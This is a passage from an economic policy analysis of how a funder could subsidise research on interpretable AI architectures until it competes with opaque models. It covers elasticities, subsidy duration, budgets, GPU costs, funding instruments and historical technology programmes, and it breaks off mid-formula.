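No published study appears to estimate ε between interpretable and opaque models. The estimates for energy range from 0.9 to 3 and are useful only for comparison. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed the values of 3 and 10 in their 2012 simulations. They reasoned that fossil and nonfossil fuels should be close substitutes once people can transport clean energy efficiently, and they left the estimation to others.

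Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how customers buy language models, using records from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Their preliminary estimates of the short-run price elasticity are just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. The ε in the formula instead describes how buyers divide their spending between opaque and interpretable models once they have had time to adjust, so these estimates should not be used for it.

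Demirer and colleagues' other findings are mixed on how readily buyers switch. The leading models change often, which suggests that customers switch when a better one appears. But open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. If buyers considered the two equivalent, closed models would receive about a billionth as much spending as open ones at ε = 10, and 1% as much at ε = 3. Closed models sell much better than that, so buyers must either switch less readily or value something the intelligence scores don't measure, such as reliability or support.

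A funder could measure ε more directly by offering customers an interpretable and an opaque model for the same task and varying their relative price. The two models would have to perform equally well, or the experiment would measure demand for capability. Until someone runs this test, ε = 3 is a reasonable central value, and ε = 10 shows how far off the calculation could be.

### How long the subsidy must last

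If research on opaque models stopped while the subsidy ran, as in the 2012 model, and interpretable models became three times cheaper every year, even a k of 100 would disappear in about four years. No funder could stop that research, so a more realistic formula lets both lines improve:

years = ln k / (ln Gᵢ − ln Gₒ)

Here Gᵢ and Gₒ are the factors by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year for interpretable and opaque models. If the cost falls sixfold each year for interpretable models and threefold for opaque ones, the gap halves annually. A k of 2 then closes in one year and a k of 100 in 6.6 years. If both costs fall at the same rate, however fast, the gap never closes.

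| Cost ratio (k) | Gᵢ/Gₒ = 1.2 | Gᵢ/Gₒ = 1.5 | Gᵢ/Gₒ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | 3.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 8.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 12.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 25.3 years | 11.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 37.9 years | 17.0 years | 10.0 years |

The worked example belongs in the first column, because 3 divided by 2.5 is 1.2. The subsidy rate can fall as the gap narrows. The required multiple is 4 at the start, 2.8 after one year, 1.9 after two and 1.3 after three. It reaches 1 shortly before the end of the fourth year, when unsubsidized interpretable research pays as well as opaque research. A funder who kept the multiple at 4 throughout would give much of the research more support than it needed.

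### How fast the opaque line is moving

Estimates of Gₒ vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four of them into a central figure equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 3.2 for running models, based on the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses this method and estimates a gain of around threefold. The other half goes to three estimates for training, equivalent to about 2.7, 2.5 and 1.1.

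Other estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a gain of roughly two to six times a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate. It tracks the models that reach each capability level with the least training compute so far, and finds that this compute halves about every two months.

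Suppose a funder is confident that interpretable models will become three times cheaper every year. A gap of k = 2 then closes in one year if Gₒ is 1.5, and in 3.8 years if Gₒ is 2.5. If Gₒ is 3 or more, the gap never closes and the subsidy never ends. All three cases lie within Tadepalli's range, so better data on interpretable models alone won't be enough to estimate how long the subsidy must last.

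Some of the disagreement comes from small samples. Epoch AI describes how fitting trends to a handful of models can produce absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Estimates also depend heavily on the method. According to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper's main approach gives a sixfold gain a year, another statistical approach gives 20-fold, and direct comparisons of models give about tenfold.

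The benefit of a new architecture also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs by training them at several sizes. At 2023 levels of compute, replacing the LSTM, an older architecture, with the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so small models benefit much less. The lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates is low because it excludes gains of this kind.

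A change of architecture produced most of the measured progress, so a new interpretable architecture could conceivably produce a large gain too. But researchers running small experiments could miss that gain, or wrongly expect a design that works well at small scale to work well at large scale. A funder whose grants are too small to pay for large training runs could therefore get a misleading value for Gᵢ.

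### What it takes to catch a moving rival

In the example, interpretable models improve faster than opaque ones although research is equally productive in both. Without borrowing, this would require about 20% more research effort than the entire opaque line receives. A real programme would have to rely on progress that carries over from opaque models, or on unusually productive researchers. If progress is proportional to effort, the gap closes only when

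carry-over + (relative effort × relative productivity) > 1

Carry-over is the share of the opaque line's proportional progress that interpretable models gain without any interpretable research. Relative effort and relative productivity per unit of effort are the interpretable line's values divided by the opaque line's. Suppose that half of opaque progress carries over and the interpretable line receives a tenth as much effort. Interpretable research must then be more than five times as productive per unit of effort as opaque research to narrow the gap. With a hundredth as much effort, it must be more than 50 times as productive.

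These requirements are somewhat too strict, because researchers in a crowded field duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68%, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, the requirement of five falls to about 2.8 and the requirement of 50 to about 16. Even 2.8 would be hard to meet year after year.

How much progress carries over to an interpretable model depends on its design. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and an interpretable model can learn from the same text. A concept module attached to an ordinary transformer also benefits from most improvements to the transformer. If 90% of progress carries over, interpretable research needs only a tenth as much effort as mainstream research, at equal productivity, to stop the gap from growing, and any more will close it. Weight-sparse models benefit less,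 particularly from chips designed for dense arithmetic.

Researchers outside the leading companies may also have fewer efficiency techniques to build on. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability. It attributes part of this difference to proprietary techniques, which it concludes may spread more slowly than people often assume. An efficient developer could adopt an interpretable design with a k of 10 or more and still match a less efficient rival's opaque model with the same compute. But a university group without those techniques would have a larger compute disadvantage than k alone implies, so who receives the subsidy could matter more than a modest change in its rate.

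Interpretable models could borrow from opaque ones through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger, more capable one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and used only 3% of the compute. But once an interpretable model caught up with the best opaque model, it would have no better model to imitate. A funder who extrapolated from years of fast progress from distillation would therefore expect the gap to close too soon.

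### Changing the other assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time in the worked example.

| Change to the example | Multiple at the start (1 + q) | Years of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| No change (k = 2, ε = 3) | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Lower cost ratio, k = 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Higher cost ratio, k = 5 | 25 | 8.8 |
| Less switching, ε = 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| More switching, ε = 10 | 512 | 3.8 |
| Buyers pay 20% more for readability | 2.8 | 2.8 |
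| Interpretable research is twice as productive | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| The lines borrow from each other, δ = 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| A 23% charge on the use of opaque models | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The funder waits two years | 25 | 8.8 |

If buyers will pay m times as much for work from an interpretable model, the cost ratio that matters to them is k/m. A 20% premium reduces the multiple from 4 to 2.8 and saves a year. At k = 1.2, the same premium removes the need for a subsidy. Nobody appears to have measured such a premium. The persistent price difference between open and closed models shows that buyers will pay heavily for something beyond measured intelligence, but it doesn't show that they want readability.

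A premium in only part of the market can still greatly reduce the required multiple if k is large. Suppose regulators required interpretable models for uses that make up a tenth of all spending on AI. Research on those models would then earn at least a ninth as much as opaque research, so the required multiple could not exceed 9. Without the requirement, it would be 10,000 at k = 100 and ε = 3. But customers in that tenth of the market would have to pay 100 times as much or use much weaker models, and they would presumably object.

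Researchers in a young field may make faster progress because nobody has yet tried the obvious improvements. If each unit of effort is twice as productive as in the opaque line, the starting multiple halves to 2. The subsidy can also end earlier, when k has fallen to 1.41, because the extra productivity makes up for the remaining gap in cost. The 1.9 years in the table is based on the same threefold yearly gain, which would take fewer people at this higher productivity. But the productivity advantage is temporary. If research becomes harder before k reaches 1, ending the subsidy early would leave interpretable research less profitable than opaque research again, and researchers would go back to opaque models. It is safer to count the extra productivity when setting the starting rate and ignore it when choosing the end date.

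Spillovers at the working value of δ = 0.5 lower the multiple from 4 to 2.4. At k = 100, they lower it from 10,000 to about 316, which is still far beyond an ordinary subsidy.

The last row of the table assumes that the funder waits two years, half of the opaque line's progress carries over, and interpretable research makes no progress of its own. The cost ratio k rises from 2 to 5, which raises the multiple at the start from 4 to 25 and the length of the subsidy from 3.8 to 8.8 years. This overstates the cost of waiting, because some interpretable research would go on without the funder. But at ε = 3 the rate rises with the square of k, so even a modest increase in k is costly.

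### Comparison with an estimated model of energy

The closest calculation based on real data is a study of the American energy sector, *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2014). It uses records of companies' research spending, patents, sales and employment from 1975 to 2004. The figures here come from the 2014 working paper, not the version published in a journal in 2016.

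Its model doesn't need an overall ε. The modeled economy makes many products, and each producer chooses clean or dirty technology, whichever is cheaper after tax. A successful innovation improves one technology for one product by about 6.3%. Modeling the choice separately for each product suits AI in some ways, since a company might use an interpretable model for credit decisions and an opaque one for writing software.

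The economists estimated the starting gap for each product from patents. Clean technology already led in 9% of cases. Dirty technology led by only a few steps in most others, by at least 20 steps in 11%, and by at least 50 steps in 2%. At 6.3% per step, 20 steps is a gap of about 3.4-fold and 50 steps is about 21-fold. By the same measure, a concept module with k = 2 is 11 steps behind, while a weight-sparse transformer with k = 100 is 75 steps behind. Clean energy therefore started with leads in some products, which interpretable AI mostly lacks, and few of its gaps were as wide as the one facing weight-sparse models.

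In the model, a clean innovation also has a 4% chance of being a breakthrough that builds directly on the dirty technology and overtakes it. The economists based this value on how often new energy patents quickly became highly cited. At that rate, a breakthrough would come after 25 innovations on average, long before small improvements could close a gap of 75 steps. If AI is at all similar, a funder of weight-sparse models should hope for a new way to use what dense models have learned, rather than expect steady gains alone to close the gap. No comparable estimate exists for AI.

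The best policy in the energy model starts with a very high research subsidy, which stays high for the first few decades and then declines. The carbon tax starts low, rises to almost 90% over about 130 years, and falls to zero by about year 180. Research switches to clean technology quickly. Production changes much more slowly, although dirty technology accounts for less than 1% of products within 100 years.

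Acemoglu and colleagues also found the best constant policy, which pays 63% of the cost of clean research and taxes carbon at 13%. Its welfare loss is only 1% compared with the best policy that varies over time. Paying 63% of the cost is like multiplying the return by 2.7. In the formula for AI at ε = 3, that multiple and a 13% charge on opaque models would overcome a k of about 2. The match with the worked example is partly luck, but it shows that closing a twofold gap takes a policy of ordinary size.

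A charge on opaque models sends customers to interpretable models and reduces what opaque developers keep from each sale. Dividing the required multiple by (1 + charge)^ε accounts for both effects, so a 23% charge reduces the multiple from 4 to 2.1 in the table. The energy model has a similar result. The economists estimated that the United States was subsidising clean research by about 43% relative to dirty research, which was enough to redirect research with a 23% carbon tax but not without one.

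A tax alone is much less attractive. The best carbon tax then rises above 300%, and the welfare cost equals a permanent loss of 1.9% of consumption, because people have to pay more for dirty energy or switch to poor substitutes before research has made clean energy cheap. A heavy charge on opaque AI models would similarly burden users when interpretable models were least able to replace them. A funder with any influence over policy would do better to combine a high research subsidy with a small charge.

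Waiting 50 years before adopting the best energy policy costs about 1.7% of consumption. According to the economists' later summary for VoxEU, it also delays the full transition by almost 250 years. The best policy after the wait is less aggressive, because the gap has grown so much that closing it quickly is no longer worth the cost. Tipping research would then take a higher subsidy rate, but the government has less reason to pay it.

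These welfare figures depend on how much harm the leading technology does. When the economists made climate damage five times as large, the welfare loss from the 50-year delay rose to about 12.5%, and the best policy afterwards was more aggressive than the original one. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm from opaque AI, so a funder who thinks it could be severe has reason to start early even if the required rate looks high.

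## Turn the rate into a budget and choose what to pay for

A subsidy rate tells a funder what share of the research to pay for, but not how much research has to happen. In the worked example, interpretable research at first earns a quarter of what the same effort would earn on opaque models, and the funder supplies the other three quarters. For any rate q, the funder's share is q/(1 + q), so

budget = research spending needed × q/(1 + q)

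The spending needed depends mainly on how much developers spend on improving opaque models, which keep getting better while the subsidy runs. There seems to be no public figure for what developers spend on making opaque models cheaper, so this estimate assumes $10 billion a year. It also assumes that 90% of their progress carries over to interpretable models, and that a dollar buys as much progress on either kind of model. Interpretable research would then need $1 billion a year just to stop the gap from growing. Closing a twofold gap in 3.8 years would take $3 billion a year, or about $11 billion in total. Because the required multiple falls from 4 to 1 over those years, the funder's share would average about 46%, or $5 billion. If only half of opaque progress carried over, the total would be about $27 billion and the funder's share about $12 billion.

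The rest would have to come from companies that expect to sell interpretable models, and they may not supply it. These models have almost no sales yet, so even a subsidy that added 300% to the revenue from them would be too small to change much. In practice, the funder would have to pay directly for research staff and computing.

### Paying researchers to change direction

Some of the best evidence on what it costs to get scientists to change direction comes from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Most applicants propose their own topics, but the NIH also issues calls that set aside money for a narrow subject, such as treating opioid abuse. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. A funder of interpretable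 AI would similarly be asking for work that most researchers have not taken up.

Myers measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that scores two documents as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare terms. Across 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, the average chance of applying was about 1 in 1,800. He then estimated how that chance depended on similarity, the money available and the number of rivals a scientist could expect. Larger sums attract more rivals, so a model that leaves rivals out underestimates the effect of money. In one version of the model, including them raised the estimated effect by about 70%.

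Money still had much less influence than similarity. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to move a scientist one standard deviation further from her past work. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year and calls the change of direction small. Myers illustrates the scale with a researcher who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, spanning one standard deviation on either side of the average, are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses.

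In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary of his study, Myers (2019) estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change 30% of her work. Changes of that size are common in his data, but few ordinary NIH grants reach $4 million. In one of his samples, the average award was worth $1.9 million over its life.

He also checked whether the money changed what scientists did by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The average award in his data was worth nearly five times its first-year cost, which suggests that the funding lasted about as long as the change in direction. A funder hoping for tipping therefore can't assume that a grant permanently changes the direction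 of its recipient's research.

The figures may not transfer well to AI. A biomedical grant pays for staff, animals and equipment, and Myers notes that a single piece of lab equipment often costs more than $100,000. An AI researcher who changes subject can keep using the same GPUs and much of the same code, but she may be giving up an industry salary that few biologists could earn. The $4 million estimate is also based on scientists' decisions to apply for grants they might not win, so a direct, guaranteed offer might recruit someone for less.

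With those reservations, moving 20 experienced researchers at $4 million each would cost $80 million, and moving 100 would cost $400 million. Myers's estimate covers research funding as well as the inducement to switch, so salaries would not be an extra cost. The $80 million is equivalent to $1 million per researcher per year for four years. If the full cost of an AI researcher were $500,000 a year, the 20-person programme would cost $40 million, and at $3 million a year it would cost $240 million.

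A funder's choice of researchers may matter more than how much it offers. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a funding call had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. For interpretable architectures, the closest researchers are those who already look for circuits in dense models. Researchers who speed up mainstream training have skills the field needs, but they would probably cost more to redirect. Doctoral students may be cheaper than either group because they have not yet built a career on something else, although the paper did not estimate this.

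In his results, targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. He knows of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus. A funder could offer one that pays an experienced researcher for six months of learning and small experiments, without requiring a paper at the end.

### What the computing costs

The price of renting an Nvidia H100 varies with the contract and who measures it. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82 for an index that combines prices from many cloud companies with surveys of contracts. At the upper end, the cloud company Nebius raised its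 pay-as-you-go price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports. The table uses $2.74 and $4.50. It assumes each GPU performs 4×10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, except in the row for Steerling-8B's actual GPU time.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, calculated from 7.6×10^22 operations | 53,000 | $145,000 | $240,000 |
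| Steerling-8B, actual GPU time | 161,000 | $442,000 | $726,000 |
| Dense model with GPT-3's compute, 3.1×10^23 operations | 215,000 | $590,000 | $970,000 |
| Weight-sparse model of GPT-3's level, 100 times as much compute | 21.5 million | $59 million | $97 million |
| Weight-sparse model of GPT-3's level, 1,000 times as much compute | 215 million | $590 million | $970 million |

The two rows for Steerling-8B differ because its 320 GPUs ran for about 21 days, three times as long as the calculation implies. During training, some chips sit idle while others finish, runs stop and restart, and new code is rarely as fast as it could be. (The dollar figures for the actual run assume that its GPUs were H100s or rent for a similar price.) A funder should budget for the longer time. If weight-sparse training were equally inefficient, the GPT-3-level model would cost between $180 million and $1.8 billion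 at the lower price.

But the calculation for weight-sparse models probably starts from too high a baseline. Developers now need much less compute to reach GPT-3's capability than they did in 2020. Gao and colleagues compare their sparse models with dense ones of comparable capability, so the penalty should apply to the compute a dense model needs today. If that is a tenth of GPT-3's compute, the cost at $2.74 falls to between $6 million and $59 million. The uncertainty about the baseline is as large as the range of the penalty, and a funder could reduce it cheaply by training a few dense models to GPT-3's level before committing to a sparse one.

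GPU rental prices can also change during a programme. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents have risen 35% since January 2026, so a grant fixed in dollars now buys about 26% less computing. A funder can protect researchers by promising GPU-hours instead of dollars, but it then bears the price risk itself. Reserving capacity early would help, since Nebius gives discounts to customers who reserve large clusters for several months, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. GPUs may also be hard to get, since SemiAnalysis lists some H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026.

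At these prices, most of a budget for concept modules would go to staff, while most of a budget for large weight-sparse models may go to renting GPUs. If 20 researchers work on concept modules for four years and repeat a run the size of Steerling-8B's four times a year, all 16 runs cost about $7 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour and the actual running time. Adding $80 million for staff brings the total to $87 million. The same team working on weight-sparse transformers could spend more than that $80 million on a single GPT-3-level model.

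Reducing the penalty from 1,000 to 100 would save about $530 million on one model, which is a strong reason to fund research on efficient sparse training before any large sparse run. Gao and colleagues suggest finding better ways to restart the many neurons that stop doing anything during training, which would waste less compute, and a more efficient way to search for which weights to leave nonzero. They are also interested in combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts designs, which could improve both speed and readability. A small group can try these ideas on small models, although it won't know until later whether the gains hold at larger scale.

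### What each instrument changes

In the 2012 energy model, a research subsidy rewards researchers for the value of their work to those who later build on it, while a tax makes users pay for the damage dirty energy does to others. For AI, a grant makes interpretable research pay better but doesn't change what customers pay. A charge on opaque models affects customers immediately, but it changes research only as developers respond to the shift in demand. The other instruments combine these effects.

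| Instrument | Who receives the money, and when | What remains when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Researchers, before or during the work | Results, code and trained people |
| Free computing | Researchers, during the work | Trained models, if the funder requires their release |
| Prizes | The winner, after meeting a target | The winning design |
| Purchase commitments | Developers, once they deliver a model that meets a standard | Customers who have built products on the model |
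| Preference in government purchasing | Suppliers of interpretable models, when they win contracts | Experienced suppliers, and agencies used to buying from them |
| Charge on opaque models | The government, each time someone pays to use one | The price advantage disappears, but some customers may have switched |

Grants suit research that is far from a product. They support people who could not afford to work for years on the chance of being paid later, and the funder can require them to publish their code and training costs. But grants do little to improve the prospects a researcher expects once the money ends. If she thinks her next job will depend on experience with dense models, a three-year grant may not persuade her to leave them. A longer commitment, or a permanent university post, would address that worry better than a higher salary for three years.

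Free computing removes an obstacle for university groups, but it doesn't create a market. It also has to come with conditions, because a researcher with unrestricted GPU-hours may sensibly use them on dense models, where results are easier to get and more people will read them. The most lasting benefit comes from releasing what the runs produce, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models, circuits and visualization software.

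A prize pays only for success, which appeals to a funder who can define success but doesn't know which of several designs will work. The rules of a prize for the lowest cost ratio would also have to set required levels of readability and capability. Competitors have to finance the work themselves, which favours established companies. When one team wins, the others get nothing, and the winner has no assurance that anyone will buy its model.

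Purchase commitments do more to raise expected returns. Under an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay an agreed price for a product that does not exist yet, if it meets a stated standard. Suppose a government promised to buy $50 million of interpretable AI services a year for five years. A developer with a 20% chance of winning all the contracts could expect $50 million in revenue before costs. If nobody succeeded, the government would pay nothing. The promise could also support research before any purchase, as long as developers believed a later government would keep it.

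Such a promise works only if the gap is small. A company might build a model with a k between 1.2 and 2 to win a $250 million contract, but at a k of 100, the same contract would buy very little. Grants are therefore better for weight-sparse transformers for now, while a purchase commitment could make sense for concept modules once an independent team has measured their cost.

Governments can also change how they compare ordinary bids. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies count poor understanding of a model's workings as part of its cost, especially in high-stakes uses. If an agency added 50% to the price of an opaque model when comparing bids, an interpretable one of equal capability could win while costing up to 50% more. A rule with no end date would keep raising the return on research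 after the grants stopped. But it would affect only government purchases, and agencies would pay the higher price until the price gap closed.

The memo acknowledges that nobody can yet rank models by interpretability and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could work on measurements. The lack of a ranking is the main difficulty with a purchasing preference. If suppliers can use post-hoc tools to get a dense model the same rating as an interpretable architecture more cheaply, they will, and the preference will not redirect research on architectures.

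Tax credits for research, which the federation also proposes, have a similar problem. A credit for all interpretability research would mostly pay AI companies for post-hoc work they already do. A university or a young company with no taxable profit would gain nothing unless the credit was payable in cash. A credit for businesses that adopt interpretable models would fit the purpose better, since it would lower the price those businesses pay.

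Of these instruments, only a charge on opaque models raises money. A 1% charge on $100 billion of sales would raise about $1 billion, enough to stop the gap from growing in the example at the start of this section. This charge is much smaller than the 23% considered earlier because its purpose is to finance the research, and it would leave customers' choices almost unchanged. Its main disadvantages are that only a government can impose it and that developers could move sales or research abroad.

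The funder could sensibly spend first on measurements and small-scale research, then on people and training runs for any design whose cost is falling, and promise purchases when k is close to 2. Announcing the later purchases at the start could make the early grants more effective, since researchers would know what they were working toward. The funder could tie the promise to independent measurements of capability and readability, so it would not have to buy a model that fell short.

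### Money now available

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists asks Congress to fund interpretability through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, but does not propose a sum. It also asks Congress to make interpretability a priority in the national plan for AI research, and suggests agreements in which agencies and companies would test models for security weaknesses and use interpretability to correct them. The plan's priorities cover the next three to five years, which would be long enough for the worked example. But the memo covers interpretability in general, and most of the research it cites explains dense models.

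Existing programmes also cover more than research on architectures. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for many kinds of alignment research, and the fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in February 2025 for technical safety research, including work on more transparent architectures and post-hoc methods. These announced totals don't show how much money is left, and none of the three funders appears to have reserved a stated amount for models that are interpretable by design.

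If all three programmes had spent everything on interpretable architectures, the total would still be less than 5% of the $5 billion in the illustration, but it would cover the $87 million programme on concept modules. A modest programme therefore lacks money partly because funders have other priorities, whereas all current safety grants combined would fall far short of $5 billion.

Private investors have put much more into post-hoc work than into designing interpretable models. Goodfire, a company best known for tools that explain and edit trained models, raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Guide Labs, which makes Steerling-8B, raised about $9 million in 2024. Two companies are too few to represent the market, but the difference fits what we would expect if customers already have dense models and want help with them.

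Companies spend far more on mainstream AI. Asianet Newsable reports that SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its AI data centres. The $87 million programme would be about 0.2% of that. CNA reports that Nebius signed four customer contracts in a single quarter, averaging more than $1 billion each. A contract of that size would pay for the GPT-3-level sparse model, even with a 1,000-fold penalty and GPUs at $4.50 an hour. Not all of this money goes to research, because companies use many of their GPUs to serve customers. Still, a large developer or a government could afford the $5 billion subsidy, but a foundation would need partners.

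### What a small budget can buy

Madsen and colleagues lack a comparison model, an identical 8B model without the concept module. A funder could train one for about $442,000 of computing, the cost of repeating the original run at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and would also have to pay engineers to prepare and check the run. Repeating the comparison with a pair of autoregressive models would take two more runs and bring the total computing cost to about $1.3 million.

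The result could change the rest of the budget considerably. At ε = 3, the funder would at first have to supply about 31% of the return if k is 1.2, and 96% if k is 5.

A similar sum could pay for the price experiment needed to estimate ε. An average discount of 25% on $2 million in sales of interpretable services would cost $500,000. The estimate would not apply to tasks that only the best opaque models can do.

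About $5 million a year could support five researchers at $1 million each, close to the size of the team that built the weight-sparse transformers. They could keep the training code working, teach new researchers and test whether each reduction in cost was harder than the last, though they would not close the gap with dense models. The group could also expand quickly if somebody found a much cheaper method, or if a serious failure of opaque models made governments willing to pay.

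Those researchers could produce something useful without building a general-purpose model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow but important set of examples, such as text involving deception or refusals. In an early test with a small code model, they changed one number in the sparse model so that a double quotation mark looked like a single one. When they passed this change through a "bridge" to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. This work helps the opaque line, but it gives a safety funder some return even if sparse models never become competitive.

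## Tell whether the research has become self-sustaining, and when to stop paying

A subsidy succeeds if researchers keep working on interpretable AI after the money ends, and a funder has to judge beforehand whether they will. Six earlier efforts to advance a technology for a limited time, three in AI and three in other fields, suggest what to measure and when to stop paying.

### Three programmes in AI

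DARPA conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The goal was to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Besides readable models, the work covered ways of presenting explanations and the psychology behind them (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The research teams worked on two kinds of problem, classifying events in multimedia data and choosing actions for an autonomous system in simulated missions (DARPA, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). They showed their first systems in May 2018.

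DARPA assumed at the start that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain, while the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, were the least accurate. That assumption doesn't specify how large the difference in accuracy is. Five years after the programme ended, the AI assistants in wide use are still ordinary dense models, so the programme did not tip AI toward a different architecture. It may well have met its own goal, though, since users can understand a dense model better without anyone replacing it.

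Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project was more clearly a bet on one design. From 1982 to 1992, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for computers that ran many processors in parallel and used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers. Even without adjusting for inflation, that investment is nearly five times the $87 million programme for concept modules.

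The engineers did build the machines, and the IPSJ Computer Museum records five models, one of them with 512 processors. But few people wanted them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, the ministry even gave its software away, and the market still showed little interest. The conventional computers that the machines had to compete with had improved quickly throughout the project.

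Some observers still thought the project worthwhile. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven most admired its planning, which brought leading experts together and shared their conclusions with Japanese industry. The *New York Times* reported in June 1992, in an article Watkins reproduces, that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, and that a successor programme, Real World Computing, was starting. These benefits are real, but a grant programme can produce them without anyone adopting the technology.

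Neural networks are the AI case that looks most like tipping. In 2004, when many researchers doubted that neural networks were practical, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) launched a programme proposed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others. CIFAR (2024) describes this as the thaw of an "AI winter". Neural networks now dominate the field, but CIFAR has never stopped supporting the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, and lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

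CIFAR also wasn't the only reason neural networks succeeded. Graphics processors made training much cheaper, and researchers assembled far larger datasets. By 2012, a network trained on more than a million labelled images could beat rival methods at recognising objects. Better hardware and more data would have helped neural networks without CIFAR, though fewer people might have been ready to use them. Interpretable designs may not benefit in the same way, because new chips have so far tended to be designed for dense arithmetic.

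### Reactors, cotton and wartime research

The US Navy unintentionally subsidised civilian light-water reactors by choosing light water for its submarines. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development, even though experts consider other designs better. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Pressurised-water reactors, a type of light-water reactor, still lead among plants under construction. Light water probably did not start far behind the alternatives. The Navy kept using light-water reactors, but civilian builders no longer needed its orders.

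The economics of French cotton spinning are much better documented. In 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. When the Napoleonic blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London. If prices are a fair guide to costs, the cost ratio was at least 2, which is at least as large as in the worked example.

From 1806, Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of Europe. His troops guarded the northern coast fairly well, but British ships controlled the Mediterranean, and smugglers brought cotton goods in through southern Europe. Spinners in northern France therefore gained much more protection than those in the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) used this difference as a natural experiment. The estimates here come from that draft, and the published ones may differ.

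She traced ship movements in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, and worked out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the wars. A kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land. On this measure, the average distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then fitted

S = department effect + year effect + γ × ln(distance)

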